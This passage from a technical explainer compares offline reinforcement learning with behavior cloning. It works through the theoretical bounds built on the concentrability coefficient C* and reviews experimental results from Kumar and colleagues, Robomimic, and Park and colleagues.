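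The quality of the data enters through one number, $C^*$. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. $C^*$ is the smallest constant for which

$$d^*(s,a) \le C^*\,\mu(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

In the maze, the best policy makes two moves, so each is half of its transitions. The six recordings contain 16 transitions, of which four go right from the Start and two go from the Junction to the Exit. The ratios for these two moves are 0.5/0.25 = 2 and 0.5/0.125 = 4, and $C^*$ is the larger one, 4. If the Exit move were missing from the data, $C^*$ would be infinite.

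In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this constant to place expert and exploratory datasets on a single scale. At $C^* = 1$, the data match the best policy exactly. At larger values, up to $1 - 1/C^*$ of the transitions can come from anywhere else. A value of 1.1 therefore allows about 9 percent of the data to be mistakes or detours, and a value of 2 allows half.

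Kumar and colleagues also assume that no trajectory has a return above 1. This assumption suits tasks that end in success or failure, such as grasping an object, and it means that no policy's expected return can be more than 1 below the optimal policy's.

### A guarantee for each method

The cloning algorithm in the analysis copies the recorded action frequencies in every state it has seen and acts at random elsewhere. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and a horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, its loss satisfies

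$$\text{Loss}(\text{cloning}) \lesssim \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors and logarithms.

The first term comes from the demonstrator's own mistakes. If one recorded action in a hundred is fatal, a policy that copies the demonstrator exactly gets through 100 steps without a fatal action only about 37 percent of the time. More recordings don't help, because they only make the copy more exact. The second term comes from states missing from the data. A state that makes up $1/N$ of the distribution has more than a one in three chance of never appearing among $N$ transitions. If most states are that rare, the probability that the policy is in an unseen state at each step is around $|\mathcal{S}|/N$. Over $H$ steps this adds up to $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$, and each such encounter reduces the return by at most 1, which is the whole return.

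For offline RL, the analysis uses a pessimistic form of value iteration, which applies the Bellman update to every state in turn. The algorithm estimates rewards and transition probabilities from the data, and then subtracts a penalty $b(s,a)$ from each estimated reward. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the action appears, and it is smaller for actions whose outcomes vary little. The proof has three main steps:

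1. The penalties are large enough that, with high probability, no estimated state value exceeds the return that the learned policy would really obtain from that state.
2. A rarely recorded action therefore cannot win through an inflated estimate. The loss is at most about twice the total penalty that the best policy would collect along its own path.
3. That total depends on how often the data contain the best policy's actions, which $C^*$ limits.

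The resulting bound is

$$\text{Loss}(\text{RL}) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}.$$

Kumar and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for an algorithm that excludes rarely recorded actions instead of penalizing them. Their bound compares the algorithm only with policies that seldom take the excluded actions.

With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million transitions, the two formulas give these values:

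| $C^*$ | Data that may come from elsewhere | Cloning bound | RL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.002 | 0.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 5.01 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 50% | 50.01 | 0.16 |

At $C^* = 1.1$, the cloning bound is five times the maximum return, so it guarantees nothing, while the RL bound has barely changed. The two bounds cross when only about 2,000 of the million transitions come from policies other than the best one.

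Kumar and colleagues show that, with perfect expert data, every learner has a loss of at least order $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ on some problem. Cloning matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The data don't show the right action in states that never appear, so without further assumptions an RL algorithm has to guess there, just as cloning does.

### Why a smaller bound does not mean a better method

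The values 0.01 and 0.11 at $C^* = 1$ are upper bounds that a better proof might lower, so they don't show that cloning is better on expert data. Rashidinejad and colleagues had already shown that the loss of a similar pessimistic algorithm also falls as $1/N$ when $C^*$ is extremely close to 1. Their bound is of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^4/N$ for returns that can reach $H$. In the example, this is 10,000 when the maximum return is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing at this size and only describes how quickly the loss eventually falls.

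Constants can also reverse a numerical comparison. Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm for single-step decisions uses the penalty $\sqrt{2000\log(2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\delta)/n(s,a)}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. With 100 states, four actions and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, an action recorded 10,000 times still gets a penalty of about 2, although rewards cannot exceed 1. With penalties this large, the algorithm would mostly choose whichever action appears most often, as cloning does. Practical methods are much less pessimistic than the theorems require, so the guarantees do not directly apply to them.

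A sound ranking needs a lower bound on one method's loss and an upper bound on the other's. Rashidinejad and colleagues provide both for contextual bandits, which are problems with many possible states but only one decision per episode. The imitator in their result picks the most frequent recorded action in each state. Suppose $C^* = 1.1$ and the wrong actions are concentrated in about a tenth of the states, where they slightly outnumber the right ones. The imitator then chooses wrongly in all of those states, and its loss stays near $C^*-1 = 0.1$ however much data it gets. The loss of their pessimistic learner is at most of order

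$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N},$$

or about 0.003 for 100 states and a million recordings. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithms. The learner doesn't need to know $C^*$ in advance.

Offline reinforcement learning's advantage over cloning depends on pessimism, as a problem with a single state shows. Suppose a log holds 1,000 presses of eleven buttons. The best button always pays 0.5 and accounts for 990 presses. Each of the other ten was pressed once and pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. There is a 94 percent chance that at least one of those ten presses paid 1, in which case a learner that picks the highest average chooses the wrong button. Cloning the most common press picks the best button, and so does a pessimistic learner, which here subtracts $\sqrt{\log(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the average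 of a button pressed $n$ times. With $\delta = 1/1000$, this penalty lowers the best button's score from 0.5 to about 0.43 and that of a button that paid 1 on its only press from 1 to about −1.2. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that choosing the highest average can leave a large loss even when more than 90 percent of the data come from the best action.

Problems with many steps are harder to analyze, because an error in one state's value also affects the values of earlier states. For these problems, Rashidinejad and colleagues give a lower bound on the loss of any algorithm. Rescaled so that returns are at most 1, it is

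$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N} + \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|(C^*-1)H}{N}}.$$

At $C^* = 1.1$ this is about 0.04 in the running example, compared with 0.12 from the upper bound of Kumar and colleagues. The two formulas are nearly the same, except that one contains $C^*-1$ where the other contains $C^*$, so for data with a substantial share of mistakes, the pessimistic algorithm is close to the best that any method can guarantee. All of these results are for problems small enough for a table. Kumar and colleagues leave neural networks, which can generalize to unseen states, to future work.

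### Does cloning get worse in longer episodes?

Much of the factor $H$ in the cloning bound comes from measuring the data in transitions rather than episodes, so it is less of a penalty for long episodes than it looks. A log of $n$ trajectories with $H$ steps each contains $N = nH$ transitions, and substituting this into $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ leaves $|\mathcal{S}|/n$. In the example, a million transitions are 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, and the term equals 0.01. It would still equal 0.01 if the same number of episodes were each ten times longer. The substitution is only a rough guide, because Kumar and colleagues assume independent transitions.

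Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a similar result for whole trajectories. They study cloning with the usual logarithmic loss. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of policies that includes the expert, and let $R$ be the largest possible total reward. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{expert}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

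The horizon does not appear in this formula. If each policy is a table that assigns one of $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions to each state, then $\log|\Pi| = |\mathcal{S}|\log|\mathcal{A}|$, so with $R = 1$ the rate is again about $|\mathcal{S}|/n$. With 100 states, four actions, 10,000 episodes and 99 percent confidence, the full formula gives 0.115. This is over ten times the 0.01 obtained by leaving out constants and logarithms.

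Earlier analyses bounded the average error per step and then multiplied it by the number of later steps that each error could affect. Foster and colleagues instead consider the probability that the copy and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. If they never disagree, their returns are the same, so the loss is at most $R$ times this probability. Both policies visit the same states until they first disagree, so the probability is the same whether the expert or the copy is in control. The copy's accuracy on the expert's episodes is therefore enough to bound its loss when it acts alone. Minimizing the logarithmic loss fits the distribution of whole trajectories, so the probability of any disagreement falls in proportion to $1/n$.

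The calculation that gave quadratic compounding error allowed one point of loss at every step, so $R = H$. In that case, the bound of Foster and colleagues grows only linearly with the horizon. It becomes quadratic if the learner has to fit a separate policy for each time step, because $\log|\Pi|$ then also grows with $H$. Most neural network policies avoid this by using the same parameters at every step. In experiments with the Walker2d robot and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that the normalized gap between copy and expert did not grow with the length of the task.

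An expert whose choices are partly random is harder to copy. The loss then falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case, and if every step can earn a reward of 1, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the horizon. The theorem also assumes that some policy in $\Pi$ matches the expert exactly. This may not hold if the network is small or if the expert is a person who acts on information missing from the recordings.

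Replacing $N$ with $nH$ removes the horizon from the RL bound as well, except in the term $(C^*-1)H/2$, which describes a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Long episodes therefore favor offline RL mainly when the data are noisy, and give little reason to avoid cloning a consistent expert.

### Two proposed advantages on expert data

Kumar and colleagues nevertheless argue that RL can be preferable on expert or near-expert data in two situations. The first is when the starting states change between recording the data and using the policy. Suppose an expert recorded 90 walks from the Start of the maze and 10 from the Landing, always taking the same best route from each room, and the trained policy has to begin half its walks at the Start and half at the Landing. Moves from the Landing make up 10 of the 210 recorded transitions but a fifth of the transitions after the change, so $C^* = 4.2$,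 even though the expert never made a mistake.

For a horizon of ten, the first term of the cloning bound is then 16, on a scale where the maximum return is 1, but a clone of these recordings takes the best route from both rooms. The bound is loose here because both wrong actions and rarely visited states raise $C^*$, while only wrong actions give a clone something bad to imitate. A shift in starting states makes it more likely that an important state is missing from the data, but the data give RL no information about a missing state either. The bounds therefore do not establish an advantage for RL in this case, although Kumar and colleagues observed one in some of their experiments.

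The second situation is a task with few critical states. A robot crossing a wide hall has many good enough actions, but it has to steer precisely at a narrow doorway. On a path along a cliff, by contrast, every state is critical. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if it has a large set of actions whose values are within $\varepsilon/H$ of the best action's, while the remaining actions are worse by a larger amount, $\Delta(s)$. A policy that takes good enough actions for a whole episode then loses at most about $\varepsilon$ in total.

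Their corollary says that a form of offline RL which stays close to the data does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, under these assumptions:

- Every policy spends at most a share $1/H$ of its time in critical states, or about one step per episode.
- The data visit each state as often as the best policy does.
- Every action in every state appears at least $n_0$ times.

In the detailed proof, the claimed advantage is larger, by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. With rewards available, the chance of choosing a bad action in a non-critical state falls exponentially with $n_0$, whereas cloning keeps copying bad actions at the rate they occur.

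The assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The detailed version of the corollary also requires $C^* \le 1 + 1/N$, so the whole dataset is expected to contain less than one transition that did not come from the best policy. If that policy takes one action per state, then covering all four actions in each of 100 states requires at least 300 transitions from other policies, even with $n_0 = 1$. The comparison also takes its lower bound for cloning from the theorem about perfect expert data, where the loss comes from missing states, but full coverage leaves no states missing.

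So the corollary doesn't reliably show that RL beats cloning on near-expert data. The mechanism behind it is still plausible when the data contain a fair number of mistakes, because offline RL can then use rewards to distinguish harmless deviations from harmful ones, which cloning can't do. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are hard to check in practice. They suggest asking someone who knows the task whether most states along a trajectory allow several good actions or an easy recovery.

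### Can noisy data be better than expert data?

Kumar and colleagues claim that offline RL with noisy data can beat cloning with the same amount of expert data. A perfect driver, for example, rarely drifts toward the edge of the road, so recordings of that driver contain few examples of getting back to the middle. Noisier recordings include more of what happens near the edge, and an RL algorithm can learn from the rewards which actions to avoid there.

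They express the benefit of noise as a coverage condition. For some threshold $b$, every state and action to which the best policy devotes at least a share $b/H$ of its time must make up at least a share $b$ of the data. Rare but relevant situations must therefore appear more often in the recordings than they would under the best policy. Their Corollary 4.2 then gives the bound

$$\text{Loss}(\text{RL}) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|}{N}.$$

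Kumar and colleagues set $b = \sqrt{H}/N$ and conclude that the loss grows only as $\sqrt{H}$, compared with $H$ for cloning. But $N$ then cancels out of the first two terms, which become $H^{1/4}$ and $\sqrt{H}$. For $H = 100$ they equal about 3.2 and 10, so the bound is about 13, although the loss cannot exceed 1, and more data does not lower the bound. The comparison also omits the factor $|\mathcal{S}|/N$ from the cloning bound. With that factor, the cloning bound on expert data is 0.01 in the example.

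The corollary's formula gives a tighter bound with a larger $b$, about 0.21 at $b = \sqrt{H/N} = 0.01$. But the proof in the appendix has another term, $|\mathcal{S}|b$, that the corollary omits, and with 100 states this term alone equals 1. With the term included and the best $b$ for the example, the bound is about 0.5. This is still weaker than the general RL bound of 0.16 for data that are half noise, and far weaker than the bound of 0.01 for cloning an expert.

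The general lower bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues also limits how much noisy recordings can help. At $C^* = 2$, ignoring constant factors, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below about 0.11 on every problem of this size. That limit falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the loss from cloning a perfect expert falls as $1/N$, so with enough data expert recordings are better in the worst case. Noisy recordings can still be better on particular problems, and Kumar and colleagues report experiments in which they were.

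The theorems do support a narrower claim. When both methods learn from the same noisy data, a clone approaches the demonstrator, including its mistakes, as $N$ grows, whereas the pessimistic algorithm approaches the best policy if $C^*$ is finite. This is a strong reason to use RL when mediocre controllers produced most of a log but the good actions appear in it often enough.

### One improvement step or many

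Some methods fall between cloning and full offline RL. One-step policy improvement estimates the Q-function of the behavior policy and gives more weight to the recorded actions with high values, then stops. Full offline RL goes on to estimate values for the improved policy, improves it again, and repeats. With $\hat A^k(s,a)$ for the estimated advantage of an action over the average action of the current policy, each step is

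$$\hat\pi^{k+1}(a\mid s) = \frac{\hat\pi^{k}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta H \hat A^k(s,a)}}{Z_k(s)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $Z_k(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A change to the maze shows why one step of policy improvement may not be enough. Suppose going up from the Start now leads through a separate corridor with a guaranteed return of 6, and going right still leads to the Junction, where the recorded walkers take the Exit a third of the time. Under the behavior policy, the Junction is worth 2.33, so going right is worth 1.33. If each improvement step picks the action with the highest value, the first step chooses the corridor at the Start and the Exit at the Junction, for a return of 6. The second step evaluates this new policy, under which the Junction is worth 9 and going right is worth 8, so the policy switches to the shorter route through the Junction. In a longer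 chain of decisions, each step may carry an improvement back by only one decision, so a single step would stop far short of the best policy.

Kumar and colleagues derive a lower bound on the advantage of many improvement steps. The bound is the sum of $\log Z_k(s)$ over the steps, divided by a factor that includes $\eta$, minus an error of order $\sqrt{C^*H/N}$ for the limited data. The term $\log Z_k(s)$ is zero when all actions of the current policy are equally good and grows when some are much better than its average. Repeated improvement therefore helps most when the demonstrator seldom took the best actions, provided the data still cover those actions well enough to estimate their values.

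They also conclude that the advantage can grow in proportion to $H$ with about $H$ steps. This is impossible under their condition that returns are at most 1, because no policy can then beat another by more than 1. The average of $\log Z_k$ has to shrink as the policy approaches the optimum. The proof supports a positive advantage in problems that need several rounds of improvement, but not one that keeps growing with the horizon.

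### The case against filtered cloning

For filtered cloning, which keeps only the best fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the second term of the cloning bound becomes $|\mathcal{S}|H/(\alpha N)$. On perfect expert data, filtering only raises the bound. Keeping the best tenth raises it from 0.01 to 0.1 in the example. On mixed data, the filter can also lower $C^*$ by removing mistakes, which often reduces the bound overall because the first term is so large. If a filter that keeps a tenth of the data lowered $C^*$ from 1.1 to 1, the cloning bound would fall from 5.01 to 0.1, slightly below the RL bound of 0.12 for the unfiltered data.

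Kumar and colleagues still prefer offline RL to filtered cloning. Their theoretical argument is that RL has a loss of order $\sqrt{H}$, while cloning has one of order $H$. But this comparison relies on the same corollary for noisy data, so it has the same problem.

A better argument is that filtering can reduce coverage. In the original maze, keeping the best third of the recordings raises $C^*$ from 4 to infinity, because no remaining recording goes right from the Start. Filtering is safe only if the best trajectories together include every action that a good policy needs. When useful actions are scattered across bad trajectories, offline RL has the advantage.

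## What do experiments show when offline reinforcement learning and cloning are compared?

The theorems bound the worst case for problems small enough to represent in a table. Only experiments can show whether their predictions hold for neural networks on realistic tasks, and early experiments gave conflicting results. In a 2021 study of robot manipulation, cloning did far better than offline RL on human demonstrations. A year later, Kumar and colleagues reported that offline RL beat cloning on most of their tasks, even when the data came from experts. The two groups used different data, policies and tuning methods, all of which affect the results.

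### Gridworlds with few and many critical states

Kumar and colleagues first tested table-based versions of their algorithms in three 10-by-10 grids. The agent earns one point at the goal and nothing once it has entered lava. Each move has a 10 percent chance of going in a different direction from the one the agent chose. Critical states are gaps in walls, where a wrong move leads into lava. One grid has a single gap on the way to the goal, and another has three. The last grid is a cliff walk in which every state is critical.

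Cloning did best with optimal recordings, so having few critical states was not enough to put RL ahead. But when the same optimal policy made the recordings from different starting points, both RL algorithms did much better than cloning. This is surprising for a table-based method, because if the expert takes only one action in each state, a pessimistic learner has no other recorded action to choose. A possible explanation is that an open grid has many equally short routes. If the recordings contain several of them, RL can prefer moves toward well-recorded states, while a clone mixes all the moves.

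The researchers also mixed random behavior into the recordings from the grid with three gaps. RL then did much better than every form of cloning, and several rounds of policy improvement did better than one. Both results agree with the theory.

### Expert recordings in larger tasks

The larger experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL) as the RL method and gave it a reward only for success. In AntMaze, a scripted controller walked a four-legged robot to a goal. In three manipulation tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, using camera images. A scripted controller recorded 5,000 episodes for each task, and the researchers discarded its failures. The Adroit tasks used human demonstrations for a simulated hand. Success rates, in percent, are averages over three training runs:

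| Task with expert data | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium, one starting point | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 |
| AntMaze medium, varied starting points | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 |
| AntMaze large, one starting point | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Open-grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Close-open-grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |
| Hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
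| Door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |

No method got above about 5 percent on the large AntMaze with varied starting points, and all of them scored zero on Adroit's relocation task. Across all eleven tasks, untuned CQL beat cloning on one and lost on nine, while tuned CQL won on eight and lost on two.

Several of these wins are so small that they are weak evidence. The differences on the pen task and the medium AntMaze with one starting point are about one and three points, less than the variation between runs. RL has its clearest advantage in the manipulation tasks. Kumar and colleagues' idea of critical states fits these tasks, because a robot arm can approach a drawer in many ways but has to grasp an object precisely. But they did not measure how many states were critical, so the results don't test that explanation directly.

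On Atari, the expert data were the last million transitions from an online RL agent's training. Tuned CQL beat cloning on five of seven games, including Asterix, where its normalized score was 80.2 against 41.1 for cloning. Cloning won on Pong (109.8 to 105.8) and Q*bert (121.5 to 98.5).

### Tuning without new trials

A Q-network's training targets depend on its own estimates, so its ranking of actions can get worse even as its error on the recordings falls. On the hammer task, the success rate of untuned CQL had a spread of 39 points across runs, compared with 7 after tuning.

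Kumar and colleagues diagnosed these problems from the learned Q-values, without running the policy:

1. For AntMaze and Adroit, they trained with seven strengths of pessimism, from 0.01 to 20, and kept the smallest one for which the values did not diverge over a million training steps.
2. If the average Q-value kept falling, as on Adroit, they concluded that the network was overfitting. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and kept the first saved version after the Q-values peaked.
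3. If the values rose and then leveled off, as on AntMaze and Atari, they suspected underfitting and added a regularizer called DR3, which is meant to increase the network's effective capacity.

Tuning raised CQL's success rate from 19 to 67 percent on the medium AntMaze with varied starting points. But the diagnosis is only a rule of thumb. On Atari, the same regularizer lowered CQL's scores on Q*bert and Enduro.

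The test setup favored cloning. For each cloning run, the researchers reported the saved version that performed best, which they could identify only by testing the policy in the environment. They chose the network size for AntMaze cloning the same way. CQL's lead therefore doesn't come from extra test runs, but it does depend on careful tuning. Someone who runs CQL with default settings should expect results closer to the untuned column.

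Differences in tuning may also explain an earlier disagreement about the Adroit tasks. The D4RL paper found that offline RL beat cloning even on expert data, while a later study by Florence and colleagues got better results from cloning. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether tuning caused the difference.

### Noisy recordings against expert recordings

The theory did not settle whether noisy recordings can be more useful than expert ones. For the manipulation tasks, Kumar and colleagues recorded another 5,000 episodes with a noisy, often unsuccessful version of the scripted controller. CQL trained on these episodes succeeded in 92.4 percent of open-grasp trials, compared with 33.2 percent for cloning the same number of expert episodes. On the other two tasks, CQL succeeded in 90.3 and 85.7 percent of trials.

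Most of this gain came from the data. On open-grasp, switching from cloning to tuned CQL on expert data added about 19 points, and switching CQL to the noisy data added another 40. The data also made the larger difference on the other two tasks. All failures had been removed from the expert data, so every expert episode ended with the same reward, and CQL had few examples of what to avoid. The noisy data included failures and a wider range of situations.

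A clone could also benefit from the wider range. Filtered cloning on only the successful noisy episodes would show how much of the gain requires value estimates, but the published comparison for these tasks does not include it. The result shows that noisy data can be very useful to RL, but it is still unknown how much of that benefit a simpler method could get.

For Atari, the noisy dataset combined half a million transitions from the end of the online agent's training with half a million from the beginning. CQL trained on this mixture beat behavioral cloning trained on a million expert transitions on five of the seven games. It scored 157.5 on Asterix against the clone's 41.1, but lost on Pong and Q*bert. CQL scored higher with the noisy data than tuned CQL did with expert data on four games, and lower on three.

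### Human demonstrations

The most prominent results in favor of cloning come from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Besides CQL, the researchers tested batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which proposes actions similar to the recorded ones and picks the one with the highest Q-value. They also trained a clone with memory, a recurrent network that reads sequences of ten steps. In the Can task the robot moves a can between bins, in Square it fits a nut onto a peg, and in Transport two arms pass a hammer between them. These are success rates in percent when the policy receives exact object positions:

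| Task | Who made the recordings | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | RL agents | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can | RL agents | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can | one skilled person | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Can | six people | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square | one skilled person | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Square | six people | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
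| Transport | one skilled person | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

BCQ beat both cloned policies on recordings from RL agents but lost to both on human recordings of the same Can task. The agents' recordings came from many stages of training and mixed good and poor behavior. The six people who made the human recordings also differed in skill, but the weaker operators mainly took longer. If the only reward is for completion and the discount factor is 0.99, as it was for CQL, one wasted step lowers the value of a successful episode by 1 percent. A Q-function has to be very accurate to represent such small differences.

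Cloning also beat two offline reinforcement learning methods, BCQ and CQL, on a dataset that included clear failures. An operator recorded two episodes from each of 100 starting arrangements, one in which a can reached its target and one in which the operator threw it out of the bin. Plain cloning of all the episodes succeeded in 64 percent of trials, compared with 45 percent for BCQ and 6 percent for CQL. Cloning only the 100 successes would probably have worked better than any of these, because plain cloning reached 83 percent on 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, although those were different recordings.

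### Memory or faulty value estimates?

Memory accounts for part of cloning's lead. Human demonstrators may act on what happened earlier in an episode, which a policy that sees only the current state cannot copy. On Transport, adding memory raised cloning's success from 17 to 71 percent. The RL methods, BCQ and CQL, had no memory, but plain cloning also had none and still beat both on every human dataset in the table.

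Memory also made mixed data more useful. On the Square task, the Robomimic study added 100 demonstrations from the least skilled operators to 100 from the best. The success rate of plain cloning fell from 59 to 47 percent, but that of cloning with memory rose from 66 to 73 percent. A policy with memory may infer an operator's skill from a few recent moves, much as a decision transformer may use history to recognize which version of an Atari agent was playing.

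A more direct test suggests that the problem lies in the Q-function. BCQ's action model was given the same architecture and settings as the clone, so the two policies differed only in how they chose among the actions that the model proposed. The clone chose at random, and BCQ chose the action with the highest Q-value. On Square with one skilled operator, the clone succeeded in 79 percent of trials and BCQ in 23 percent. With six operators, the rates were 53 and 4 percent. Choosing among plausible actions by Q-value therefore worked worse than choosing at random.

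When it ran, BCQ chose from 100 proposed actions at each step, so such errors had many chances to affect its choice. An action with only a 2 percent probability under the model has an 87 percent chance of appearing among 100 proposals. If the Q-function overestimates its value, BCQ will choose it nearly every time it appears, while the clone will rarely choose it.

CQL's very low scores are weaker evidence against offline RL. The team tuned it mainly on the easy Lift task with recordings from RL agents, because it performed poorly on the harder human datasets. CQL was also very sensitive to its settings. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered its success rate on human demonstrations of Lift from 93 to 21 percent.

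Kumar and colleagues' results on Adroit also suggest that human data are not always a problem for CQL. Cloning and tuned CQL both succeeded about 58 percent of the time, averaged over the four tasks. In these experiments, careful tuning let RL match a clone without memory on human demonstrations but did not give it a general advantage.

### How many test runs does a result need?

Selecting the best policy from a training run can take many trials. The Robomimic team saved as many as 40 versions of each policy, ran each version 50 times in simulation and reported the highest success rate. This took up to 2,000 test episodes per training run, far more than most people could run on a real robot.

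The highest of many noisy measurements also overestimates the true success rate. Suppose all 40 versions have a true success rate of 50 percent. A measurement based on 50 episodes has a standard error of about 7 points, so if the measurements are independent, the best of the 40 will average about 65 percent. This effect raises the scores of every method in the study, but it is smaller for methods with success rates near 0 or 100 percent.

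Without test runs, even a clone is hard to select. A common practice in supervised learning is to keep the version with the lowest error on held-out data, which the team compared with keeping the final version:

| Clone with memory, one skilled operator | Lowest held-out error | Final version | Best version in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Transport | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |

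The held-out error reached its minimum early and often rose afterward while the success rate kept improving. Stopping at the minimum would have produced policies that almost always fail, so the final version was a much better default for cloning in these tasks. On a real robot, the team tested the final version 30 times per task. It lifted a cube in 97 percent of trials and moved a can in 73 percent, but almost never completed the hardest task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it.

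An offline RL user has more settings to choose than a cloning user, such as the strength of pessimism, and may need to compare more candidate policies. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, which found cloning preferable when few online evaluations are available. Diagnosing a training run from its Q-values can reduce the number of online evaluations needed, but the user still has to trust the diagnosis.

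### Policies that can represent several good actions

Cloning also improves when the policy can represent several actions for the same state. A network with a single output averages them, which sent the walker in the maze example into a wall. The Robomimic team's main clones output a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, which can keep the actions separate. Replacing the mixture with a single output hardly affected the clone with memory when one person had made the recordings. When six people had made them, the same change lowered its success rate from 78 to 58 percent on Square and from 65 to 27 percent on Transport.

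Both larger and smaller networks could lower success. On Transport, adding layers lowered it, possibly through overfitting, and so did reducing the size of the memory. On Square, replacing the large image network with a shallow one lowered the success of image-based policies from 82 to 50 percent.

Offline RL can use expressive policies too. Ding trains consistency models, networks that turn random noise into an action in one or a few steps, both by cloning and with a Q-function. A fair comparison should therefore give both methods the same kind of policy and the same history, because an advantage for cloning may otherwise come from its network.

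### From value estimates to actions

Accurate Q-values help only if the learner can turn them into a good policy. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested value learning and policy training separately. They used methods that finish learning values before training a policy, so they could train several policies from the same Q-function. They also varied the amount of data for each step independently, in more than 15,000 training runs across eight environments.

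One way to obtain a policy is weighted cloning, as in implicit Q-learning (IQL). Another is the approach of TD3+BC, a policy gradient toward higher $Q$ with a cloning term. A third option proposes actions from a clone and picks the one with the highest value, much as BCQ does. These are average scores over all data sizes:

| Task and value method | Weighted cloning | Policy gradient | Best proposed action |
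|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data, one-step values | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| AntMaze large, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| AntMaze large, one-step values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy gradient matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value method. On Walker, replacing weighted cloning with the policy gradient roughly doubled the score, whereas switching from one-step values, which estimate the return of the behavior policy, to IQL hardly changed it. On the large AntMaze, the value method mattered more, because the agent had to learn from rare rewards over long, mediocre trajectories.

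Park and colleagues offer three reasons for the weakness of weighted cloning:

- It produces only actions that lie between recorded ones. If the recorded headings range from 0 to 90 degrees and the best heading is −10, it cannot reach it.
- A few examples can dominate training. One with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^{2}$, so the policy effectively learns from a small part of the data and can overfit.
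- All weights are positive, so training tries to make even bad recorded actions more likely. If each state appears only once, a large enough network can memorize every action regardless of its weight, which amounts to plain cloning.

This finding complicates one of Kumar and colleagues' comparisons. On noisy Atari data, CQL clearly beat one-step policy improvement on five of seven games, which they took as evidence for taking many improvement steps. But their one-step method obtained its policy through weighted cloning, which may explain part of the gap. The size of this effect is uncertain because Atari has discrete actions, while the tasks of Park and colleagues have mostly continuous ones.

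Park and colleagues advise always using the policy gradient. But the policy gradient also follows an unreliable Q-function's mistakes more closely. BCQ has an optional component that shifts its proposed actions toward higher Q-values. When the Robomimic team turned this component on for human demonstrations of the Can task, success fell from 89 to 8 percent. The advice therefore fits tasks where Q-values are reasonably accurate near the recorded actions.

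### Good actions in familiar states, poor ones elsewhere

Offline RL policies may fail mostly in states that the recordings don't cover. Park and colleagues tested this on six D4RL tasks. They measured how much each policy's actions differed from a trained expert's in states from the training data, held-out recordings and the policy's own runs. They then let the agents keep learning by acting in the environment.

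In many of the tasks, performance improved while the policy's actions in the first two sets came no closer to the expert's. The gap shrank only in states that the policy itself reached, and the gap in those states was the best predictor of performance. Distance from an expert is an imperfect measure, because a different action may be just as good. Still, the result suggests that these policies had already learned most of what they could about familiar states.

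Cloning has the same problem with unfamiliar states, so better value estimates for recorded states may give RL little advantage over it. Data that covers more states addresses the problem directly. When Park and colleagues added noise to an expert's actions during recording, IQL generally performed better, even though the recorded actions were worse. CQL's success on noisy manipulation data is consistent with this result.

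Another remedy uses the Q-function while the policy runs. Before each action, the program can shift the policy's choice slightly toward higher value:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

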